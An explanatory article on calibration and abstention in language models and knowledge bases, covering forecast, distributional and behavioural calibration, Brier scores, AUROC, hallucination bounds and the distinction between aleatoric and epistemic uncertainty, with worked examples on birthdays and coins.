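# Calibration and "I don't know": language models that always answer and knowledge bases that mark their gaps

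## What calibration, abstention and not knowing mean

A system is calibrated when the confidence attached to a set of its answers matches the share of those answers that are right. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and researchers now apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce fluent text in reply to almost any question. A knowledge base, by contrast, is a store of explicit statements that a program can query, and the program can return "unknown" when no statement matches. People disagree about whether a system that cannot reply "unknown" can still be calibrated, partly because they use "calibrated" in at least three senses.

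### One question, two systems

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test of DeepSeek-V3, an open-source language model, in May 2025. Asked for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told to answer only if it knew, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts. His birthday is in autumn. The paper also describes a system that would avoid this error. It combines a fixed list of questions and answers with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for anything else.

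The difference comes from how the two systems produce a reply. Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens; Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, compute it in the usual way, as a sum of logarithms. Three different dates in three attempts suggest that no single date held most of the probability. The person asking could not see this, because each reply was one date in the right format.

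Developers build these models in two stages. Pre-training produces a base model that has only learned to predict text, and post-training shapes it into an assistant. Neither stage gives the model a lookup table of facts. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* (2026) explains that these models predict plausible continuations and do not retrieve verified facts. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that appears as fact in the output.

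A knowledge base stores statements in a fixed form, often a subject, a relation and an object. Wikidata, a public knowledge base from which Kissling and colleagues take their test facts, links the subject "Balach Marri" to the object "Afghanistan" through the relation "died in". To answer a query, a program fills in the subject and the relation, leaves the object blank and searches for a match. If it finds none, the missing statement counts as false under the closed-world assumption and as unknown under the open-world assumption.

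The reply "I don't know" is an abstention: the system declines because it lacks the answer. A policy refusal looks similar, but the system declines because a rule forbids it to answer. For example, a developer may forbid a chatbot to disclose private birthdays that appear in its training text, and a database may withhold a record from users without the right permissions. Counting these refusals as abstentions overstates how much the system does not know.

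### Three senses of calibration

*Forecast calibration* is the oldest sense, and the usual one when the word stands alone. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers a forecaster who states a chance of rain each day over a very long period. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days he gives a 30 percent chance, and the shares also match at every other value he uses. His calibration curve, which plots observed shares against stated chances, then runs along the diagonal. Similarly, a language model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a share p are correct.

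Calibration does not by itself make forecasts good. Dawid points out that a forecaster could be calibrated by announcing the long-run frequency of rain every morning, whatever the sky looked like. He reports that many people treat calibration as a minimal desirable property.

A weather forecaster states a number, but a language model's confidence has to be measured. Kissling and colleagues study three measures: the probabilities the model gives to a list of candidate answers, the agreement among its answers when the statement is reworded, and the effect of adding words such as "possibly" or "certainly". For Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 11 percentage points when they used the top candidate's share of the probability. It fell below 5 points when they used the top candidate's lead over the runner-up, although the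 model's answers were the same. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore about both the model and the method used to measure its confidence.

*Distributional calibration* compares a model with its training text and involves no stated confidence at all. Kalai and colleagues first fix a threshold probability, equal to one divided by the number of plausible wrong responses. A birthday in a fixed format has 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. They then take every response to which the model gives more than the threshold. Call this set A. Its total probability in the model's output is p̂(A), its total probability in the training text is p(A), and the measure of miscalibration is

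δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|.

A small δ means good distributional calibration, and the standard pre-training objective tends to make δ small. This is a weak requirement because it concerns a single threshold, and two extreme cases show how much it can differ from the everyday meaning of calibration. If a model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates, no date has a probability above 1/364, so the set A is empty and δ is zero. The model is perfectly calibrated in this sense, yet it outputs a wrong date 364 times in 365. The database that outputs "I don't know" for every birthday it lacks puts all its probability on that one response. If the training text nearly always follows such a question with a date, p(A) is close to zero and δ is close to one, so the database is badly calibrated in this sense even though it never makes an error. The theorem that ties calibration to hallucination uses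 δ, and a reader who has Dawid's forecaster in mind will misread it.

*Behavioural calibration* is also a proposal of Kalai and colleagues, and it concerns what a system does. A tester states a threshold t along with the question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is

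p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs one point, and at t = 0.9 it costs nine. A behaviourally calibrated system answers when its chance of being right exceeds t and abstains otherwise. To check this, the tester compares the rates of right and wrong answers across several thresholds, and never has to ask the system for a percentage.

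### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A language model can behave like Dawid's lazy forecaster. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) imagine a model that is right 60 percent of the time and gives every answer a confidence score of 0.6. Its forecast calibration is perfect, but the score doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. The score lacks discrimination, which is the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

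The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Because only the order of the confidences matters, a model can discriminate perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example if it gives 99 percent confidence to every right answer and 98 percent to every wrong one.

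Meteorologists distinguish these properties under other names. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, whose website is a standard guide to checking forecasts, uses "reliability" for the agreement between forecast and observed values and "resolution" for the ability to sort events into groups with different outcomes. It notes that a forecast can have resolution even when it is wrong.

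The Brier score responds to both properties. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. For answers that are either right or wrong, its modern form is the mean of (p − x)², where p is the confidence and x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a constant 50 percent scores 0.25. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large and run from 0 to 2. In his example of ten rain forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the forecaster scored 0.19. A constant forecast of 30 percent would have scored 0.42, even though it matched the observed frequency exactly.

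These measures assume that every question gets an answer. When a system may abstain, three more quantities matter. Coverage is the share of questions it attempts, attempted accuracy is the share of those it gets right, and accuracy is the share of all questions it gets right. Accuracy is therefore coverage multiplied by attempted accuracy. Yona and colleagues ask evaluators to track both accuracy and attempted accuracy, because a system can avoid every error by answering almost nothing.

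### Ten questions

An invented example shows how the measures behave. A language model and a store of facts are each asked for the birthplaces of the same ten people. The model answers all ten questions. It gives five answers 80 percent confidence, and four of those are right. It gives the other five 40 percent confidence, and two of those are right. The store holds four of the birthplaces, all correct, and returns "unknown" for the other six. The middle column of the table keeps the model's answers but changes every confidence to 60 percent.

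| Measure | Model | Same answers, 60% throughout | Store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Attempted accuracy | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.24 | undefined |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.50 | undefined |

The model is perfectly calibrated here because it gets four of five answers right at 80 percent confidence and two of five right at 40 percent. For the Brier score, each right answer at 80 percent adds 0.04 and the wrong one adds 0.64, while each right answer at 40 percent adds 0.36 and each wrong one adds 0.16. The total is 2.0, or 0.20 per question. For AUROC, the six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer in 2, and the other 10 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. The flat 60 percent forecast is equally well calibrated, so its Brier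 score is worse only because of the loss of discrimination.

Suppose a tester now sets a threshold of 0.5, so the model abstains whenever its confidence is lower. It then answers five questions and gets four right. Coverage drops to 50 percent, attempted accuracy rises to 80 percent, and accuracy falls to 40 percent, the same as the store's. Under the scoring rule above, the model earns three points, compared with two for answering everything and four for the store.

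The store's last two entries would stay blank even if we assigned confidence to its answers. Treating its four answers as fully confident would give them a Brier score of zero, but the six abstentions would still have no probability and no answer to mark right or wrong. AUROC can't be computed either, because the store gave no wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

An evaluator can fill the blanks only by adopting a convention, and the score then depends largely on that convention. Kissling and colleagues describe voting schemes that reject a prediction when the rewordings disagree too much, and a rejected prediction counts as zero calibration error "by design". (For their own experiments they chose a method that always yields an answer.) Under that convention, a store that returned "unknown" to all ten questions would have a perfect calibration score. The evaluator could instead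 read "unknown" as an even spread over the possible birthplaces, but someone would then have to decide which places to include, because the store contains no such list.

### What "representing not knowing" can mean

Every language model already has one form of not knowing, which is probability spread over many answers. If the distribution over possible dates for an event is nearly flat, the model in some sense lacks the date, and a researcher can detect this by reading the probabilities or sampling many replies. Spread is an imperfect sign, because a model may divide its probability among several wordings of one correct answer. The distribution over sentences then looks flat even though the model has the fact.

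A knowledge base returns "I don't know" automatically when a search fails. For a language model, "I don't know" is one more string of tokens, whose probability competes with those of the possible answers. A base model that matched its training text would produce those words about as often as people had written them after similar questions, and that frequency need not depend on which facts the model lacks.

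Assistants can say they don't know when a prompt invites it, but the results vary widely between models. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) tested 57 models on the names of invented microbial species and explicitly allowed the answer "NA". About 66 percent of the roughly 11,400 replies were "NA", and about a third assigned the non-existent species to a group. The rate of these made-up answers ranged from 0.5 percent for gpt-5-nano to 92 percent for llama-3.2-3b-instruct. The result is stronger evidence that models can answer "NA" than that they use the answer well, because a model that answered "NA" to every name, real or invented, would have had a perfect score on this test.

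The remaining form is second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which probability is right rather than about whether the event will happen. A forecast of a "25–30%" chance of rain expresses a little of it through the width of the range. Mitchell and Ferro, who work on how to score such ranges, observe that earlier studies of forecast performance had assumed one precise number. Dawid saw little use for the notion of a "true" probability behind a forecast, and thought it usually better to treat the forecast as an estimate of the event itself. He also proved that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however strong the evidence to the contrary, and he doubted that any realistic forecaster would be that confident.

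People who disagree about calibration and "I don't know" mostly disagree about which of these forms a system needs. Some think calibration needs only probabilities, because a system that spreads its confidence correctly has already represented its ignorance. Others think a forced answer hides ignorance, because the same answer with the same probability can come from good evidence of an even chance or from no evidence. A third group thinks a system has to mark its gaps explicitly, because neither a probability nor an empty search result can show whether a fact does not exist or nobody has recorded it.

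## The case that calibration needs no way to say "I don't know"

Forecast calibration compares a system's confidence with the share of its answers that are right, so a system can be calibrated without having a symbol for ignorance. People who take this position accept that systems lack many facts, but they hold that low probabilities, or probabilities spread over many answers, already show this lack of knowledge.

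The model from the birthday example that spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates also has perfect forecast calibration, because its confidence in any date it names is 1/365 and it is right about that often. Kalai and colleagues remark that a chatbot would sound unnatural if it said "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th", but its stated confidence would still be accurate.

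On this view, a system supplies probabilities, and the people using it decide later when it should abstain. A hospital and a pub quiz team could set different thresholds for the same system. Kissling and colleagues tested gemma-7b, a model with seven billion parameters, without giving it an "unknown" option. Afterwards, they discarded its answers wherever its confidence, averaged over five wordings of the same statement, fell below 10 percent. That removed about a tenth of the questions and raised accuracy on the rest by 8 percentage points.

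### Forecasters who know nothing

The simplest case is a forecaster who says 60 percent every time and is right 60 percent of the time. To be calibrated, he needs to know only his own long-run accuracy.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster can become calibrated with no theory of the weather and no data beyond past forecasts and outcomes, even if an opponent controls the weather and tries to make him miscalibrated. If he follows a fixed rule, the opponent can win by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and keeping it dry otherwise. Foster and Vohra therefore let the forecaster randomize his forecasts. The opponent may know his method and the whole history, but not the result of today's draw.

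A simpler version of the argument, which Foster published in 1999, shows why this works. The forecaster uses only a fixed list of values, such as 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent. For each value he keeps a tally of the rainy days that followed it, minus the number that the forecasts implied. If some value has a tally of zero, he announces that value. Otherwise, because the tally at 0 percent can never be negative and the tally at 100 percent can never be positive, there must be two neighbouring values where too much rain has followed the lower one and too little has followed the upper one. He tosses a weighted coin to choose between them. If it rains, announcing the lower value moves its tally further from zero, while announcing the upper value moves its tally closer to zero. A dry day has the opposite effects. With the right weights, these effects nearly cancel whether or not it rains.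 In the long run his calibration error shrinks to roughly the gap between neighbouring values, and he can make that gap as small as he likes.

If a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can be calibrated, calibration can't require a way to say "I don't know." The result also shows that calibration is a weak requirement.

### Why training on text produces calibration

Developers train a base model to predict text, and Kalai and colleagues argue that distributional calibration follows from this, even though it is not usually a training goal. The standard training objective is to minimize cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to the text x. This applies even though the model predicts one token at a time, because, as Kalai and Vempala point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), predicting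 each next token and fitting whole documents are the same objective if we ignore the amount of computation required.

Recall that A is the set of responses above the threshold, and that δ is the gap between p̂(A), its share of the model's output, and p(A), its share of the training text. Now multiply the probability of every response in A by a factor s, and then divide all the probabilities by their new total so that they again add up to one. The new total is 1 + (s − 1) × p̂(A), and the loss becomes

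new loss = old loss − p(A) × ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1) × p̂(A)).

At s = 1 the model is unchanged, and the slope of this expression is p̂(A) − p(A), which has size δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so the model is not at a minimum.

For example, suppose that responses in A make up 70 percent of the training text but only 50 percent of the model's output. The slope is −0.2, so raising s lowers the loss. The loss is lowest at s = 7/3, where responses in A make up 70 percent of the output, matching the training text.

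The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment and that training comes close to a minimum. Both are plausible for a large base model, but neither is guaranteed. An auditor can also check δ directly by drawing samples from the training text and from the model, then comparing the share of each that lies above the threshold. The argument does not require the model to say "I don't know".

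### How calibration leads to errors

The same property also leads models to generate falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala give the invented example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. People write sentences like this all the time, so a good predictor of text must give them some probability. But one that a model makes up is almost certainly false. They proved that a calibrated model without prompts must generate such falsehoods at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text.

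"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" defines calibration over pieces of information rather than tokens. Pieces that the model generates with a probability of about z should appear, on average, in about a fraction z of natural text. The paper avoids token-level calibration because it can be trivial. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, is naturally calibrated on tokens but mostly produces gibberish.

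Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and to "I don't know" responses by comparing generation with a simpler task. Imagine a test in which half the items are true responses from the training text and half are plausible false ones, chosen at random. The test-taker has to label each item as valid or not. We can use a language model for this by labelling a response as valid whenever its probability is above the threshold. The bound, in its basic form without prompts, is

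err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

- err is the error rate, meaning the total probability of false responses in the model's output.
- err_iiv is the share of items that the model mislabels in the test. The letters stand for "Is-It-Valid".
- |V| is the number of valid responses and |E| is the number of plausible false ones. The threshold is 1/|E|.
- δ is the distributional miscalibration at that threshold.

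The proof has two cases, one for each way the labelling can fail. In one case, the model labels a false response as valid. That response has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, and the model must generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that weight. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice its test weight to the model's rate of generating errors.

Suppose instead that the model rejects true responses because their probabilities are too low. Twice the weight of these mistakes equals the share of training text below the threshold. The share of the model's own output below the threshold is nearly the same, differing by at most δ. True responses make up only a little of that share, because there are at most |V| of them below the threshold and none has a probability above 1/|E|. False responses must make up the rest.

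The bound holds for any base model trained on error-free text. Real text contains errors, and the paper predicts that they will raise the error rate. How much the bound matters depends on err_iiv. If no pattern separates true responses from false ones, the model can only guess in the test, so err_iiv is close to one half and err is close to one. If the model can tell them apart, as with spelling, the bound allows an error rate near zero.

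### A worked example with birthdays

Birthdays are facts without a pattern, because one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. For such facts, the 2025 preprint proves a more specific bound in Theorem 2 (Theorem 3 in the *Nature* version). The bound uses the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. "I don't know" does not count as an answer.

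The singleton rate matters because of an estimator that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The share of a sample that consists of items seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 percent of training examples are birthdays that appear once, then about 20 percent of further examples would be birthdays missing from the training data, which a model cannot learn. For the proof, nature might as well choose the missing birthdays after training has finished, since the training data had no influence on them.

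With a probability of at least 99 percent,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Take 100 million training examples, a singleton rate of 20 percent and 364 wrong dates per person. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4, so the third term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or about 0.015. This leaves

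err ≥ 0.18 − δ.

A well-calibrated base model, with δ near zero, will therefore give a wrong date in at least 18 percent of its responses. A system that makes no errors must have a δ of at least 0.18. The bound is close to the best possible, since some algorithm provably reaches δ = 0 with an error rate of at most about 0.20 in this example.

The bound depends heavily on the sample size. With one million examples, the third term grows to about 0.12 and the guaranteed error rate drops to about 0.08. With 10,000 examples, the bound guarantees no minimum error rate. The bound also covers only arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that appear several times in its training text, such as the titles of articles, or to get arithmetic wrong. Models do make such mistakes, but they must have other causes.

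These errors do not count against forecast calibration. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the dates has accurate probabilities. The error arises when the system draws one date and presents it without its probability. Defenders of the position consider this a fault in how the system reports its answer.

### The database and the calculator

Kalai and colleagues themselves reject the idea that hallucination is unavoidable. Their counterexample is the database with a calculator described earlier. It never hallucinates, so by the bound its δ must be large. In a summary for OpenAI, they write that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

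The database's δ is large because it outputs "I don't know" on questions where people write a date. Suppose these make up 20 percent of all questions. All of the database's output lies above the threshold, but only 80 percent of the training text does, so δ is 0.2.

This does not count against the database's forecast calibration, because its stored answers are all correct and its abstentions, like those of the store of birthplaces, give no forecast to score. The database also does well on behavioural calibration, since at any threshold above 1/365 it answers when it has the fact and abstains when it could only guess. It is badly calibrated only in the distributional sense.

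Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, conclude that making a model less calibrated is not enough to cure hallucination. They work in the original setting of Kalai and Vempala, without prompts, and define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. A calibrated model must innovate if a substantial share of the facts is missing from its training data. A model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. For example, a model that gave 1 January for every unknown birthday would be badly calibrated and nearly always wrong. Das and Srivastava also show that more training data cannot by itself remove the problem while the model keeps innovating.

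The result rests on the strong assumption that all statements outside the training data are equally likely to be true. This assumption doesn't hold for the calculator, which can output sums that nobody has written down before and get every one right, because arithmetic follows rules. The assumption is more reasonable for facts that don't follow rules, and the database avoids errors about those facts by never going beyond what it has stored.

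The theorems therefore support the view that a system needs some way to hold back an answer if it must avoid false statements about arbitrary facts, but does not need one if it only has to be calibrated, in either the forecast or the distributional sense.

### Evidence from real models

Multiple-choice tests offer a direct check, because the model must choose a letter and cannot abstain. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) includes two plots of confidence against accuracy on such a test, which both papers on hallucination reprint. GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, the post-training stage in which developers reward the responses they prefer. The match was clearly worse afterwards. Kalai and Vempala interpret the plots as a sign that post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration, though they note that a multiple-choice test does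 not measure the kind of calibration in their theorem. The plots describe only one model from 2023, but they show that a system limited to four letters can have good forecast calibration.

Calibration is harder to measure on open-ended questions because a model can word the same answer in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models had good forecast calibration, although nobody had trained them for it. The explanation resembles the rescaling argument. A base model should be calibrated over meanings if it can easily predict, before it starts to write, how its answers will divide among them. Reinforcement learning damaged this calibration, and so did asking the model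 to reason step by step, which makes the final answer harder to predict at the start.

Kissling and colleagues tested recall of individual facts and got more mixed results. They tested 16 models on 7,731 facts covering 60 relations, such as where a person died, and gave the models a list of candidate answers for each fact. Most relations had about six or seven candidates, while others had 60, and no list included "unknown". To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted the answers by confidence into 20 groups of equal size and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The table shows the errors for four of the models in percentage points. For the last column, the researchers asked for each fact in five wordings and chose the least confident of the five answers. They then added up the confidence of every wording that gave this answer and divided by five.

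| Model | Accuracy | Error: top candidate's share | Error: lead over runner-up | Error: five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-7b | 62% | 7.7 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| opt-6.7b | 43% | 15.4 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| gpt2 | 13% | 29.5 | 15.7 | 10.0 |
| roberta-large | 21% | 44.1 | 29.1 | 14.4 |

The row for opt-6.7b supports the position best. The model was wrong more often than right and had no way to abstain, but its confidence over five wordings was within about 2.4 points of its accuracy. Using five wordings requires about five times as much computation as using one. With the simplest measure, the models were consistently overconfident.

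RoBERTa-large is a masked model, which learns to fill in blanks, so researchers have to piece together a substitute for the probability of a sentence. The other three are causal models, which predict text from left to right and so assign a proper probability to every sentence. To control for accuracy, Kissling and colleagues paired causal and masked models with similar accuracy. Gpt2-large and roberta-large were both about 21 percent accurate, but their Brier scores were 0.16 and 0.28 when confidence was measured by the lead over the runner-up. The other four pairs showed the same pattern. Kissling and colleagues think the main reason is that masked models lack a well-defined sentence probability, which fits the view that good calibration comes from having the right kind of probabilities.

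Adding words of doubt or confidence to the test statements did little to reduce error. Adding "possibly" slightly raised the average error across all 16 models and clearly lowered it for only a few of the larger ones. Phrases such as "I'm 50% confident that" raised it by two to three points on average. This is weak evidence about abstention because the researchers wrote these words and the models only scored them.

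The size of these errors also depends on the test. When the researchers lengthened the list of candidate answers, the causal models' confidence fell faster than their accuracy, which reduced the error. The researchers doubt that their figures would hold in everyday use, where nobody supplies a list of possible answers.

### Calibrated and useless

The main objection is that a calibrated system can still be useless. Kalai and Vempala concede that a constant forecast is only "trivially calibrated". The constant forecaster gives 60 percent both to his answer for Einstein's birthday, which appears in countless texts, and to his answer for the birthday of someone mentioned in a single obituary. A person who relies on him cannot tell which answer to check. Foster and Vohra's forecaster is arguably worse, because his numbers change daily and look like judgements about the weather but reflect only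 his past errors.

Defenders of the position can reply that the constant forecaster lacks discrimination, which is also a property of probabilities. A system that gave 99 percent to its answer for Einstein's birthday and 1/365 to its answer for a stranger's could be both calibrated and informative without a way to say "I don't know".

The figures from Kissling and colleagues allow a rough check of whether real models achieve it. Gemma-7b is right 62 percent of the time, and a forecaster who gave every answer 62 percent confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.23. The model itself scored 0.13 when its lead over the runner-up was used as its confidence, so that confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. For gpt2, which is right 13 percent of the time, the constant forecaster would score 0.11 and the model scored 0.18, so assuming a 13 percent chance every time would have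 worked better on these questions than using the model's confidence. Kissling and colleagues also found that calibration tended to improve as accuracy rose, but they worry that this is mostly because the models were right more often, with little improvement in how well they detect their own mistakes.

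## The case that a forced answer cannot report ignorance

A system can be calibrated, and can separate right answers from wrong ones, without showing whether its uncertainty comes from chance or from missing a fact that someone else could look up. People who hold the second position think a forced answer hides this difference.

Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and so can be reduced with more information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure about this as about a coin toss, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word.

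### Why the same spread can mean two things

A language model's probabilities for the next token always add up to one. Suppose one user asks a model to name any day of the year, and another asks for a stranger's birthday. The model might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 in both cases, first because every date is a good answer, and then because it has no information about the stranger.

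Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace the problem to the requirement that probabilities sum to one. If we record what we know as a list of candidates, we can add one without changing the status of the others, and a longer list means that we know less. With probabilities, giving more to one candidate takes the same amount away from the rest. We therefore usually express complete ignorance by giving every candidate the same probability, which is also how we express exact knowledge that the candidates are equally likely.

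An even division also depends on how we describe the candidates. Suppose we know only that a cube's sides are between 1 and 2 centimetres long. If we spread our probability evenly over the lengths, the chance that the sides are shorter than 1.5 centimetres is 50 percent. A cube with sides of 1.5 centimetres has a volume of 3.375 cubic centimetres, and the possible volumes run from 1 to 8. If we spread our probability evenly over the volumes instead, the chance of a cube smaller than this is (3.375 − 1)/7, or 34 percent. The same ignorance has produced two different forecasts. Similarly, a model would give one chance that a stranger was born in France if it spread its probability evenly over countries, and another if it spread it evenly over cities.

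Defenders of ordinary probability reply that the source of uncertainty does not matter to someone who has to choose. A person who must bet immediately faces the same odds on the coin as on "kichwa". Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept this for forced decisions, but note that people can often refuse, wait or gather more information. An assistant with a search engine could find the stranger's birthday, but searching would not improve its choice of an arbitrary day. The case that a forced answer cannot report ignorance is therefore strongest for systems that can do something other than answer.

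Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that neither kind of uncertainty is absolute, because each depends on how we set up the problem. For example, if a model receives an additional measurement for each case, outcomes that looked random may become predictable, although the model may then need more data to learn the pattern. A claim that a language model is "epistemically uncertain" therefore has to specify what information the model could have had.

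### Two coins

A coin example shows what a single probability leaves out. One coin is fair, and the other is a trick coin with either two heads or two tails, though we have no reason to think one more likely than the other. For one toss, the chance of heads is 1/2 with either coin. But if we toss the same coin twice, the results match half the time with the fair coin and every time with the trick coin.

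Hüllermeier and Waegeman use a third case, a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The probability of heads on one toss is also 1/2. The last column of the table gives the expected Brier score for forecasting the second toss after seeing the first.

| Coin | Heads on first toss | Two tosses agree | Brier score for second toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
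| Unknown bias | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.22 |
| Two heads or two tails | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

The difference comes from second-order uncertainty, in this case about the coin's own chance of landing heads. If that chance has an average of 1/2 and a variance of v, then

chance that two tosses agree = 1/2 + 2v.

The variance of the probability of heads is 0 for the fair coin, 1/12 for the coin of unknown bias and 1/4 for the trick coin. A forecaster who receives a new coin every day, tosses it once and always announces 50 percent is perfectly calibrated with all three kinds. Nobody can determine from single tosses whether the forecaster was facing chance or ignorance.

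The example also shows the limits of the argument. The probabilities for a pair of tosses also add up to one, but they distinguish the coins. The fair coin gives 1/4 to each of the four possible pairs, while the trick coin gives 1/2 to two heads and 1/2 to two tails. The difference disappears when we ask about only one toss. A language model can assign probabilities to texts of any length, including texts with two answers, so the sum-to-one rule does not by itself stop the model from representing ignorance.

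### Richer ways to record ignorance

One alternative replaces the single probability with a set of probabilities. The set contains only 1/2 for the fair coin, but both 0 and 1 for the trick coin. A wide set shows that the evidence does not settle the chance, and new evidence can rule out some of its members.

Another is the belief function, from the theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed. The weights still add up to one, but some weight can go to a group of answers without being divided among them. Suppose a witness reports that a coin landed heads. We think there is a 70 percent chance that the witness is reliable, and an unreliable witness tells us nothing. We put 0.7 on "heads" and leave the other 0.3 on "heads or tails". The belief in an answer is the weight on that answer alone, and its plausibility also includes the weight on any group that contains it. Heads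 has a belief of 0.7 and a plausibility of 1, while tails has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.3. Someone limited to ordinary probabilities would have to divide the remaining 0.3 between heads and tails without any evidence for how to divide it. Someone who knew nothing about the result would put all the weight on "heads or tails", which is close to what a knowledge base does when it returns "unknown".

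These representations have drawbacks. If the chance that an answer is right lies between 30 and 80 percent, and the threshold for answering is 50 percent, the range is not enough to decide whether to answer without an extra rule, such as using the lower end. A very wide set of distributions may also prevent learning. If we start with every possible distribution over a coin's bias, even after a hundred heads in a row the set still includes some that favoured tails so strongly that they have barely changed. The chance of another head would still range from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

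### Why ordinary training does not teach it

A developer might try to train a model to report a second-order distribution, which gives a probability to each possible value of the chance. For ordinary probabilities, developers can use losses such as the Brier score, which reward honest forecasts. Do such losses also work for second-order distributions?

The simplest version fails, as Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) show in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. Several research groups had trained models by averaging an ordinary loss over the second-order distribution. With the squared loss behind the Brier score, an outcome x and a reported distribution with mean m and variance v, this average is

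(m − x)² + v.

The second term penalizes any spread, so the model always does better by setting v to zero. For the trick coin, a report that divides its weight between 0 and 1 has a loss of 0.5, while a report that the coin is certainly fair has a loss of 0.25. The number of observations makes no difference. After one head and one tail, the model minimizes its loss by reporting certainty that the chance is 1/2, as it would after a million of each.

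Developers often add a term that rewards spread. Bengs and colleagues note that one version of this reproduces Bayesian inference, with the added term acting as the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data. The reported uncertainty therefore depends partly on that assumption. Nobody can check the reported distribution against a sample of true chances either, because each coin has only one true chance.

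Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, extend the criticism to losses in general and conclude that no loss seems to encourage faithful second-order reports in the way that the Brier score encourages faithful ordinary forecasts. With the two coins, for example, the loss compares a report with one toss, and the chance of heads is 1/2 for both coins. Any given report therefore has the same expected loss whichever coin we use, so no loss can make one report uniquely best for the fair coin and a different report uniquely best for the trick coin.

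This is a strong result about training in which the loss is computed from one outcome at a time. It doesn't rule out Bayesian methods with explicit priors, or training on several outcomes from the same source.

### Asking for two answers

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question. The model predicts the first answer, then sees it before predicting the second. If seeing the first answer improves the second prediction, the model lacked information about the question. When a coin is known to be fair, seeing one toss doesn't help the model predict the next, but seeing one toss of the trick coin lets it predict the next with certainty.

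They prove that using the first answer whenever it helps is equivalent to second-order calibration, a stronger property than forecast calibration. Second-order calibration requires the variance a model reports to match how much the true chances vary among questions it treats alike. Their experiments covered ambiguous images, artificial language tasks and navigation.

The same test distinguishes the two requests about dates. Two strangers who each pick a day at random will agree one time in 365, while two accurate records of the same person's birthday will always agree. A model that initially gives every date equal probability could still distinguish the requests by changing its second prediction for the birthday after seeing the first answer.

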